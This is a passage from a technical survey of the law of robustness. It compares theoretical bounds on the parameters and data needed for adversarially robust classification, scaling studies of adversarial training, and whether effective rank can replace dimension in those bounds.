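Unbounded weights are less of a problem for networks on real computers than the counterexample suggests. A 32-bit weight has at most 2³² values, so p weights define at most 2^(32p) functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22p. The simplest version of the theorem covers any finite class of functions, so it applies to such a network with a logarithmic factor of about 22, whatever the size of the weights. The counterexample requires a parameter precise enough to pick one function from a list that grows with the dataset.

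### Do the loss and the output match?

The original theorem covers squared error and a single output, but most classifiers use cross-entropy and have one output per class. In 2025, Das, Batra and Srivastava proved a version for losses that are Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. The convex function u² gives squared error, since y² − f² − 2f(y − f) = (y − f)². Negative entropy gives cross-entropy when every label is a single class.

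Their version also covers several outputs, but Peter notes that its lower bound is divided by the number of outputs, K, and that the number of examples it needs grows as K³. For squared error, Peter's own version divides the bound by only √K, and the sample size doesn't depend on K. The estimate of p depends on the square of the bound, so with 1,000 classes their version lowers the estimated capacity by a factor of a million and Peter's by a factor of a thousand. Peter's bound has no such loss if the label noise is independent of the input, or if we measure smoothness as the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants.

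Peter's version requires the vector of outputs to have length at most 1. Class probabilities satisfy this, but raw scores don't.

Because rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant, von Berg and colleagues replace the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Their theorem covers a finite set of two-class classifiers on isoperimetric data, with p standing for the logarithm of the number of classifiers and p ≥ n. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the set achieves. With high probability, every classifier whose training error rate is at least ε below R* has a class stability of order at most

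(1/ε) · √(cp/(nd)),

apart from a term of order √(c/d), up to a logarithmic factor. With c = 1, d = 1,000 and the factor 1/ε left out, this is about 0.03 when p = n and 0.3 when p = 100n. A class stability of order 1 takes about nd parameters, as in the original law. The result needs mild conditions on the shape of the input space and of the decision regions, and without them the bound weakens to order p/(n√d).

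For networks with continuous weights, the theorem sets an upper limit on a different quantity, the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the class stability, so limiting it doesn't limit the class stability, and a network could be more robust than the ratio suggests.

Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated class stability by attacking each image with increasingly large perturbations. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off in both fully connected and convolutional networks. The same trend appeared in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which have no useful Lipschitz constant. Standard measures based on the size of the weights did not follow test accuracy in the same way.

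These experiments support the claim that larger networks can be more stable, but they don't test whether the threshold is near nd. The estimates also depend on the attacks, since a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The fully connected networks were far from good classifiers, with only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Has anyone pruned the network?

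Pruning removes most of a network's weights, but counting only the remaining weights can understate the network's capacity, because the choice of which weights to keep can also store information about the training labels. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), whose result Peter summarises, therefore use an effective parameter count, which is the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the data and the pruning mask (the list of weights kept).

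Suppose we keep 10,000 of a million weights. If we choose them at random, the mask contains no information about the data and the effective count is 10,000. If we choose them using the data, the mask can contain at most the information needed to specify 10,000 positions among a million, which is about 56,000 nats. The effective count is then at most about 66,000, still far below a million.

### Is smoothness on the training data the right outcome?

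The law bounds the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits its training data, but most users want to know its robust accuracy on new data. The sum of bumps from the previous section has enough parameters and a small Lipschitz constant, yet it is useless on new inputs.

In *Does Order Matter*, Mandal and colleagues connect smoothness with robust error on new data in four steps. Suppose a function fits the training data to ε below the noise level σ² and has Lipschitz constant L, and an attacker can move each input by ρ.

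1. The attack raises the average squared training error by at most 2Lρσ + L²ρ².
2. The expected error on new data can't be below σ², so the gap between the error under attack on new data and on the training data is at least ε − (2Lρσ + L²ρ²).
3. A gap of this size is possible only if functions with Lipschitz constant L are flexible enough to match random signs on the training points. Allowing the attack increases the relevant measure of flexibility by at most a constant factor.
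4. In d dimensions, functions are that flexible only if L is of order at least n^(1/d).

So the attack doesn't change the order of Wu and colleagues' bound. The argument requires the guaranteed gap in step 2 to be positive, which holds only for small L. With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.24 and ρ = 0.1, L must be below 2.

The result doesn't show that a model with nd parameters, or one with a small Lipschitz constant, will have high robust accuracy. Showing that would require an upper limit on the error on new data, which neither the law nor this extension provides.

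Mandal and colleagues also compared the two scaling rules on MNIST. They trained 100 convolutional networks with roughly 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 images, and stopped training each one when its test loss had not improved for ten epochs. For each network, they measured the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of training images. This ratio grew roughly as n^0.16 · p^0.03. The law's formula would give n^0.5 · p^(−0.5), and Wu and colleagues' formula would give n^0.1 if d = 10, so Mandal and colleagues concluded that Wu and colleagues' rule fits better.

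This is weak evidence against the law of robustness, because both rules are lower bounds on the best possible fit and the training did not encourage the networks to be smooth. The fitted formula also explains only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of the measured ratio.

The way the ratio was measured may explain the result. Mandal and colleagues passed every output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. If most outputs end up near these limits, the largest ratio is about 2 divided by the distance between the two closest images that the network classifies differently. That distance depends on the images and hardly at all on network size, which would explain an exponent for p close to 0. For random points in ten dimensions, the smallest distance shrinks as n^(−0.2), so the ratio would grow as n^0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent runs from 0.105 to 0.212,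 which includes 0.2 but narrowly excludes the 0.1 predicted by Wu and colleagues' rule.

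## Extra data and capacity shown by other arguments

Several results that do not use the law of robustness also show that robust classification requires more data or more parameters than ordinary accuracy does. Some concern the number of training examples. Others concern the number of parameters, and apply even when the labels contain no noise.

### The Gaussian model

The clearest result about data comes from two overlapping clouds of points that Schmidt and colleagues studied. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector with d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. Each coordinate of a data point contains Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε.

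We can estimate θ by multiplying each training point by its label and averaging the results. To classify a new point, we take its inner product with this estimate and predict the sign. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough for an error of at most 1%. For d = 10,000, we can calculate directly that the noise variance can be as high as about 42. Each coordinate of the example is then mostly noise, but the weak signal adds up over the 10,000 coordinates.

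Small shifts add up in the same way. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging reaches a robust error of at most 1% with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for ε up to 1/4. One example is still enough if ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 for d = 10,000. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples the expected robust error is almost 50%, hardly better than giving every point the same answer.

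The proof of the lower bound assumes that the coordinates of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If they are all smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every point in the positive class and add it to every point in the negative class. Given only what the examples reveal about θ, the two classes then have the same distribution. With d = 10,000, σ² = 100 and one example, the typical coordinate is 0.1 and the largest is about 0.4, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can nearly always do this.

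The bound applies to methods that must work for almost any θ. Schmidt and colleagues note that a method that uses prior knowledge of θ, perhaps built into a network's architecture, could need fewer examples, and that real images may be less noisy than the model's data.

### A model where rounding removes the cost

In the second model, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of θ and of the data is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of a data point agrees with its class with probability 1/2 + τ. One example is again enough for 1% ordinary error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

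Linear classifiers still need more examples to be robust here, on the order of ε²d/log d, and none can withstand shifts above 3τ. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for 1% robust error too.

MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously, thresholding made no significant difference.

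They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted almost the whole training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% without an attack. Since the network had enough capacity to fit its training data robustly, its low robust accuracy on new images suggests a shortage of data.

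### Unlabelled and generated data

The extra examples don't all need labels. Suppose one labelled example from the Gaussian model, with d = 10,000 and σ² = 100, gives a classifier with 16% error. We can use this classifier to guess labels for a large unlabelled set and then average as before. The wrong guesses cancel part of the signal, which shortens the average by about a third but hardly changes its direction.

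*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, learning robustly from unlabelled data takes the same number of examples as learning from labelled data, up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture, and Schmidt himself co-wrote another reply, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) found substantial gains on CIFAR-10 from a cheaply made set of unlabelled images from a different source.

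Generated images can also meet much of the need for extra data. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

Generated data also carry outside information, however. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that reached 78.1% guaranteed robust accuracy with a million generated images, which had been filtered using a model trained on 940 million other images. The same paper reports that the gains from extra data eventually fade unless the network also grows.

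### Fitting every labelling robustly

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) measures capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

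Suppose n training points in d dimensions are all more than 2δ apart, and an attacker can move each one by up to δ. Gao and colleagues prove that any class of classifiers that can robustly fit every such set, whatever its labels, has VC dimension at least of order nd.

The proof places n/2 tiny clusters far apart. Each cluster has d points, one along each coordinate axis from the cluster's centre. A flat boundary can separate the positive points in a cluster from the negative ones, however they are labelled. Two balls of radius δ, one on each side, can then cover the two groups, because the surface of a large ball is almost flat at the scale of a tiny cluster. A class that can label any n separated balls in every possible way can therefore do the same for all nd/2 points. For example, 1,000 balls in 100 dimensions give 50,000 points.

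A VC dimension of order n log n is enough for fitting without robustness. A network with p parameters and a fixed number of layers has a VC dimension of at most order p log p, so robust fitting at fixed depth needs about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The law of robustness gives the same order, but this argument does not depend on label noise or isoperimetry. In deep networks the VC dimension can grow as p², and the minimum number of parameters falls to order √(nd).

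This requirement is much stricter than fitting one dataset, because the class has to fit every labelling of every arrangement of separated points, under attacks as large as the separation allows.

### Attack radius and separation

Later work studies how the number of parameters depends on the robustness ratio ρ, which is the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At ρ = 0 there is no attack, and at ρ = 1 the attack balls around the closest two such points touch.

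Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that, for ρ = 0, about √N parameters can fit any labels on N mildly separated points, and that fewer cannot. N coin-flip labels contain N bits of information, and so few parameters can store them only because each weight is a very long number. With 32-bit weights, we would need at least N/32 of them. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) reports that the minimum rises to order N when points can be exponentially close together, so separation matters even without an attack.

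Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give upper and lower bounds for every ratio between 0 and 1. Up to logarithms, and apart from d parameters for the input connections, the numbers that suffice are:

- √N when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d)
- N·d^(1/4)·√ρ for larger ρ up to 1/(5√d), if we accept errors on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball
- N·d²·ρ⁴ above that.

Part of the lower bound comes from the width of the first hidden layer. Suppose the dataset consists of the origin, which has one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes, which have the other. A first layer with m units reduces each input to m numbers, so there are at least d − m independent directions in which an input can move without changing those numbers. If m is below ρ²d, two points with different labels can be perturbed within the allowed distance so that they produce the same m numbers,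 and no later layer can separate them.

For a dataset of MNIST's size, with N = 60,000 and d = 784, the formulas give the following, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters necessary | Parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 155,000 | 2.3 billion |

Robustness requires nothing extra when the ratio ρ is tiny, but at ρ = 0.5 the bounds differ by a factor of about 15,000. The product nd, 47 million, lies between them. The published version of *The Cost of Robustness* adds that the gap closes at every ratio when d is roughly N or larger.

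Kim and colleagues also refined the VC-dimension argument to give a minimum of order N/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, this is only a third more than N. It reaches Nd only when ρ is at least √(1 − 1/d), which is about 0.9994 for MNIST, where d = 784 pixels.

The number of parameters also depends on whether weights set to zero are counted. Kim and colleagues count them, and by their count the networks that *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) constructs take about Nd² parameters at any ratio. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts only nonzero weights and shows that about Nd are enough when ρ is below 1/2.

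*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) studies width alone. If the width stays fixed at k units while the number of training points N grows, the largest attack radius that a network can always withstand shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/k). To keep the radius fixed, the width has to grow with log N. This limit matters little in practice because the constant in the proof is 2,416. With ten units per layer, the bound rules out nothing until N reaches about 3 × 10¹⁸.

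All these minimums are for the hardest dataset of a given size. Li and colleagues cite evidence that classes in real datasets are often much further apart than the attack radius, so the smaller ratios may be the ones relevant to real data.

### Robustness on new data

Fitting the training points robustly may be far easier than classifying new points robustly. Li and colleagues prove that the latter can require a number of parameters exponential in the data dimension d, even when a linear classifier labels every unperturbed point correctly.

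The construction places points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes. An attacker can erase this difference. A robust classifier must then determine the label from the grid position, and the labels may follow no pattern. With ten positions per coordinate and d = 20, the classifier has to store 10¹⁹ arbitrary labels. Any network with too few parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant, however small the attack.

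Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on test images because of this lack of expressive power, not because of poor training methods. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves a related upper limit on robust accuracy on new data when robust fitting is much harder than ordinary fitting.

Real images probably don't resemble an arbitrary table. Li and colleagues show that ordinary classification would also take exponentially many parameters if we assumed only that the classes were separated. They consider this result unrealistic because ordinary networks do well in practice. The same objection applies to patternless labels on a grid.

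If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent depends mainly on k instead of d. With k = 10 (roughly the published estimate for MNIST), d = 784 and classes 0.1 apart in some pixel, the formula in Li and colleagues' lower bound gives about 2 parameters, leaving out its unknown constant, so we can learn almost nothing about MNIST from it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024 through more data and better use of computation, which also suggests that networks had not reached an exponential barrier.

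### Scaling studies of adversarial training

Scaling studies find that model size, data and computation can partly replace one another. This suggests that robustness has no fixed parameter threshold for each dataset, since we would expect models below such a threshold to fail however long they trained.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 79-million-parameter network reached 71.59% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same computing budget. According to all of the paper's fitted formulas, the older network was too large for that budget.

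*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but that they did learn more from each example during adversarial training.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured this effect in text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The training used GCG, an attack that searches for text that changes the model's answer. The goal was to cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value.

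The number of adversarial examples needed fell in proportion to model size to the power −0.42, so a model ten times larger needed about 62% fewer. However, each example takes more computation in a larger model, and total computation rose as model size to a power between 0.35 and 0.60, depending on the task and training recipe. A model ten times larger would therefore need 2.2 to 4 times as much computation. A fit that left out the largest model still predicted that model's computation to within the 95% interval, although the study used only two random seeds per size. When training used a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no model reached the target.

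*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate on image models falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions, which don't search for a model's worst case, so it is weak evidence about adversarial robustness.

### The effective rank of the Gaussian model

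Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model is simple enough to test effective rank exactly. With the linear kernel, the effective rank of a kernel matrix approaches that of the population covariance as we add points. The two classes mirror each other, so the data have mean zero and covariance θθᵀ + σ²I.

Take d = 10,000 and σ² = 100. The variance along θ is 10,000 + 100 = 10,100, and the variance along each of the other 9,999 directions is 100. These add up to 1,010,000, so the shares are 0.01 once and 1/10,100 for each of the others, which together make 0.99. The entropy is

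0.01 × log 100 + 0.99 × log 10,100 = 0.046 + 9.128 = 9.174,

and the effective rank is exp(9.174), or about 9,640.

The attack radius appears nowhere in this calculation. To see how it affects the number of examples, we can use the averaging classifier. Let s = √(1 + σ²/n), the factor by which noise lengthens the average of n examples. If the coordinates of θ come from a standard normal distribution, a new point's worst-case score is positive on average by

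(√d/σ) × (1/s − ε√(2/π))

standard deviations. An error of 1% requires this to be 2.33, which we can solve for s and then for n.

| Noise variance σ² | Shift allowed per coordinate ε | Effective rank | Examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9,640 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 9,640 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 9,640 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 9,640 | about 220 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 8,250 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 9,940 | about 1,180 |

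At a noise variance of 100, the number of examples rises from 6 to about 220 while the effective rank stays at 9,640. Above a shift of about 0.96, this classifier cannot reach 1% error with any number of examples. The table shows how many examples are enough, but fewer might do, because averaging may not be the best method and, at ε = 0.5, Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound shows only that one or two examples are too few.

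Effective rank increases with the noise, as it should, but far too weakly. Raising the variance from 100 to 400 increases effective rank by only 3%, while the number of examples needed grows almost eighteenfold. Effective rank also responds too strongly to the dimension. If d rises to a million and σ² to 1,000, effective rank grows about 103-fold, but the number of examples needed at ε = 0.5 rises only from 67 to about 290.

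The effective rank is close to 10,000, the number of weights in the linear classifier. But the classifier has that many weights whether or not anyone attacks it, so the match doesn't measure the extra capacity needed for robustness.

If we measure the effective rank on the training set, it could misleadingly match the number of examples needed. In 10,000 dimensions, a few dozen noisy points are almost perpendicular to one another, so the kernel matrix of 67 examples has an effective rank just below 67. The rank would seem to predict the number needed only because we computed it from that many examples.

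When τ is about 0.0498, each coordinate in the Bernoulli model agrees with its class about 55% of the time, and the covariance has exactly the same eigenvalue shares as in the Gaussian model with σ² = 100. Both models then have an effective rank of 9,640. In the Bernoulli model, rounding makes robust classification possible with no more examples than ordinary classification, for any shift below 1. But in the Gaussian model, a shift of only 0.5 raises the number of examples the averaging classifier needs from 6 to 67.

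## Putting an effective rank in place of the dimension

People have had to guess the dimension d in the law of robustness. Effective rank counts directions, so it is a natural candidate to replace d. We could compute it from the data and multiply it by the number of examples to get the required capacity. Whether this works depends on which properties of d the proof requires.

### What the proof needs

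The dimension enters the proof only through isoperimetry, as the ratio d/c, which determines how close smooth functions of the data stay to their means. Peter points out that the law therefore holds on any space with a distance and a probability distribution, where d is a parameter of the concentration assumption and need not be the number of coordinates. Let D be the largest value of d/c for which the data satisfy isoperimetry. The law then gives a lower bound of order √(nD/p) on the Lipschitz constant.

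We can calculate D for Gaussian data. The derivation and worked example below are our own, so we show each step for readers to check. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, scaled so that the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of their covariance matrix Σ add up to 1, which makes the average squared length of an input 1.

1. Write each input as x = Σ^(1/2) g, where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
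2. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) stretches distances by at most √λ₁. If f has Lipschitz constant L as a function of x, it therefore has a constant of at most L√λ₁ as a function of g.
3. By a standard theorem, a function of g with Lipschitz constant M differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2M²)).
4. Setting M = L√λ₁ gives 2 exp(−t²/(2λ₁L²)). This is the isoperimetry condition with d/c = 1/λ₁.

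The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the effective rank based on the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is 1/λ₁. It equals d when all d eigenvalues are equal, as it should.

No larger value would be correct. The coordinate along the leading direction is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 and is normally distributed with variance λ₁, so its tail falls off at exactly this rate. Peter's theorem for log-concave data also depends on the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

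The Shannon version is never smaller than the largest-eigenvalue version, so using it in place of d could give a stronger bound than this argument proves.

### One long direction and 10,000 short ones

In the long-tailed spectrum used earlier to compare the versions of effective rank, one direction has half of the total variance and each of 10,000 others has 1/20,000, so the effective rank is 200 and the largest-eigenvalue version is 2. For a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the argument above gives a requirement of about 2n parameters, whereas using the effective rank would give 200n.

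This argument can prove only 2n, but we can do better. The law also covers mixtures of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, and we can turn a single Gaussian into a mixture by cutting it into thin slices of width w across the long direction.

1. The long coordinate is independent of the short ones. Within a slice, the short coordinates are therefore still Gaussian, with variance 1/20,000 each.
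2. Hold the long coordinate fixed. By the Gaussian argument, f then deviates from its mean no more than a normal variable with variance L²/20,000 would.
3. Now average f over the short coordinates. The result depends only on the long coordinate and changes by at most Lw within the slice. By a standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, it deviates no more than a normal variable with variance L²w²/4.
4. The two variances add, so each slice satisfies isoperimetry with D = 1/(1/20,000 + w²/4).

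Slices between −5 and 5 are enough, because an example falls outside that range with probability only 1.5 × 10⁻¹². Covering the range takes 10/w slices.

The cost is in the number of examples. A smooth function can have a different mean in each slice, so the noise has to average out within every slice separately. Peter's condition for m components of this kind is nε² ≥ 2¹² m log(16m/δ). For ε = 0.5 and 99% confidence it gives:

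| Slices | Width | D | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2 | 121,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 390 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 13,300 | 230 million |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 19,600 | 1.3 billion |

D is 2 without slices and approaches 20,000 as the slices get thinner. The effective rank is 200, which matches neither value. D passes 200 at about 71 slices, which takes 13.5 million examples, but nothing special happens there.

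Even if we ignore the long coordinate, any two inputs are about 1 apart. We can therefore fit any labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 2.2 by placing a bump of radius 0.45 around each training point, and 10,001 parameters per point are enough to do this.

Constant factors could account for the difference between 200n and 10,001n, so we let the number of short directions, N, grow. If each has a share of 1/(2N), the effective rank is 2√N. For a fixed Lipschitz constant and a large enough sample, the slicing argument shows that the number of parameters must be at least of order nN, up to logarithms, and the bump construction shows that n(N + 1) are enough. The required capacity therefore grows in proportion to N, while the effective rank grows only as √N.

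Slicing becomes impractical when there are several long directions, because the numbers of slices multiply. Suppose ten directions have a share of 1/20 each and the other half of the variance is again spread over 10,000 directions. Without slicing, D is 20 and the effective rank is about 632. Cutting each long direction into 32 slices of width 0.1 produces 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells but raises D only to 40. The effective rank is therefore far above anything the argument can prove with a realistic sample.

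### Curved surfaces and scale

Real images are not Gaussian, and their pixels are not free to vary independently. Bubeck and Sellke therefore hoped that the d in the law could be the dimension of the surface on which the images lie. They give a condition under which this is true. If the surface has k dimensions and its Ricci curvature is at least of order k everywhere, a theorem of Mikhael Gromov implies that the law holds with k in place of d. (Positive Ricci curvature means, roughly, that straight paths leaving a point spread apart more slowly than they would in flat space.)

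A sphere of radius 1 is the model case. A 10-dimensional sphere has D of order 10 even if it sits in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. Its points spread equally over 11 coordinates, so every version of effective rank is 11, and all the measures nearly agree. A flat surface does not meet the curvature condition, which would be hard to check for photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke also note that a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if it had dimension d/r², because a function with a given Lipschitz constant can change less across a smaller sphere. This is why D can exceed the number of coordinates in the slicing example. After slicing, the remaining 10,000 directions have a total variance of 1/2, so r² = 1/2 and D = 10,000/(1/2) = 20,000.

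Effective rank uses only shares of the variance, so it does not change with scale and is poorly suited to data in tight clusters. On a scale where a typical image has length 1, an ImageNet cluster with intrinsic dimension 40 and a radius of 0.24 would behave like a 700-dimensional one. The scale of the clusters could therefore explain the gap between the published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet and the forecast of 700 or more, but testing this would require measuring how widely the clusters spread.

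### From inputs to kernels

If the rows of X are the N inputs, the linear kernel matrix XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, which is N times the matrix of average products of coordinates. Ospanov and Farnia give the same identity for any kernel, with features in place of coordinates, so every version of effective rank has the same value for either matrix.

For centred Gaussian inputs, the largest-eigenvalue effective rank of a linear kernel matrix therefore estimates D. The inputs must be centred because isoperimetry concerns deviations from the mean, and the mean affects the eigenvalues of an uncentred matrix. Sample size affects the largest-eigenvalue version less than the Shannon version. With 500 points from the example with one long direction, the largest-eigenvalue version would still be close to 2, but the Shannon version would be about 44 instead of 200.

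With any other kernel, the eigenvalues describe the spread of the features, while the law concerns smoothness in the inputs. To get from one to the other, we need to know how much the feature map stretches and shrinks distances. Peter notes that a map with Lipschitz constant A multiplies the isoperimetric constant by at most A², so D for the features is at least D for the inputs divided by A². For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, the squared distance between two feature vectors is

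2 − 2 exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) ≤ ‖x − x′‖²/σ²,

which gives A = 1/σ. A bandwidth of 0.01 can push the effective rank close to N, but it guarantees only a ten-thousandth of the original D in feature space. The dataset and the capacity it requires have not changed. Converting a bound on smoothness in feature space back to the inputs also requires a limit on how much the map shrinks distances.

Even the largest-eigenvalue version of effective rank can fail for features, because features are rarely Gaussian. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle, and the similarity of the points at angles θ and θ′ is the average of cos(j(θ − θ′)) over j = 1, 2, …, 50. This kernel has 100 features, the cosines and sines of jθ divided by √50. These features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so every version of effective rank is 100.

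Let f be the distance, in feature space, from a point to the nearest point on the upper half of the circle. This function has Lipschitz constant 1. It is 0 on the upper half and above 1.3 on nearly all of the lower half, because the features of points more than about 4 degrees apart are almost perpendicular. Its variance is therefore at least about 0.4. Isoperimetry limits this variance to 4/D, so D is at most about 10.

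The data here are one-dimensional, and the obstacle to a smooth fit is that the training points are crowded together. When d = 1, Wu and colleagues' lower bound of order εn^(1/d) means that the Lipschitz constant grows at least in proportion to n, whatever the kernel. They also show that the bound has the right order in n, because for suitably placed points, linear interpolation between neighbouring training points gives a constant of at most 2n^(1/d).

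### Two models of the same size

Even with the correct D, the law gives only a lower bound, and training may not reach it. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two types of model whose training outcome we can calculate. Each outputs a weighted sum of fixed features, and gradient descent finds the exact fit that keeps the weights closest to their starting values.

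They measured a model's sensitivity at a new input z by multiplying the length of z by the length of the output's gradient at z. If the sensitivity is 3, moving z by 1% of its length changes the output by at most about 0.03. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the data and the model grow.

A random-features model passes the input through k neurons with fixed random weights and trains only the k output weights. The law's bound, √(nd/k), shrinks towards zero as k grows. Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is nevertheless at least of order n^(1/6), so widening the model cannot make it robust. The theorem assumes noisy labels, isoperimetric inputs of length √d, k much larger than n and d, and n somewhat smaller than d^(3/2). The activation function's slope must also have a nonzero average over standard normal inputs, which is true of tanh but not of x².

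The proof shows why width does not help:

1. Because the model fits the noise, its sensitivity is at least √d/2 times the standard deviation of the noise times the Frobenius norm of a matrix A(z). (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.) A(z) describes how much each training label affects the gradient at z.
2. Apart from a smaller correction, the norm of A(z) is at least the norm of an "interaction matrix" divided by the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix. That eigenvalue is at most of order kn/d.
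3. The interaction matrix combines the gradients of the features at z with the centred features of the training points. Its norm is of order k√(n/d).

Multiplying these gives √d · k√(n/d) ÷ (kn/d) = d/√n, where the width k cancels. Since n is below d^(3/2), d is above n^(2/3), so d/√n is above n^(1/6).

The second model is the NTK version of a two-layer network with 2k neurons, in which training adjusts the p = 2kd first-layer weights. Bombari and colleagues proved that if the activation function is even (it gives the same output for u and −u), the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. This bound matches the law, so the model becomes robust once p is of order nd, up to the same logarithm.

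However, the result requires k to be at most of order d and n to be at most of order k. It therefore covers only datasets with roughly no more examples than dimensions, which excludes MNIST.

Experiments on synthetic data and on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the theory. Sensitivity kept falling as the models grew with the even activation x², but with tanh it levelled off at a much higher value in both types of model.

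The NTK proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix and the largest singular value of the interaction matrix. Neither proof uses the effective rank of the kernel matrix, which could not replace these quantities. If a kernel matrix has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1 and we reduce one of them to a millionth, the effective rank falls only from 100 to 99. But the formula for the fitted weights contains the inverse of the kernel matrix, and the largest eigenvalue of that inverse rises from 1 to a million.

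A quantity related to effective rank has a minor role in the random-features proof. The probability that the first step holds depends on the squared Frobenius norm of A(z) divided by the square of its largest singular value. This ratio is the largest-eigenvalue effective rank of A(z)A(z)ᵀ, a matrix that changes with the test input z.

### Effective ranks of the tail

Effective ranks do decide another question about fitting noise. A linear model with more weights than examples can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible on new data. This is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) describes when it happens, using two effective ranks that leave out the k largest eigenvalues of the input covariance:

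r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²).

With the k largest eigenvalues removed, r_k is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the largest of them, and R_k is their participation ratio. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) describes r_k as a truncated version of the usual effective rank. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Fitting the noise does little harm on average if k*/n and n/R_{k*} are both small. The signal can then lie in a few directions with large eigenvalues, while the noise is spread over many directions with small ones.

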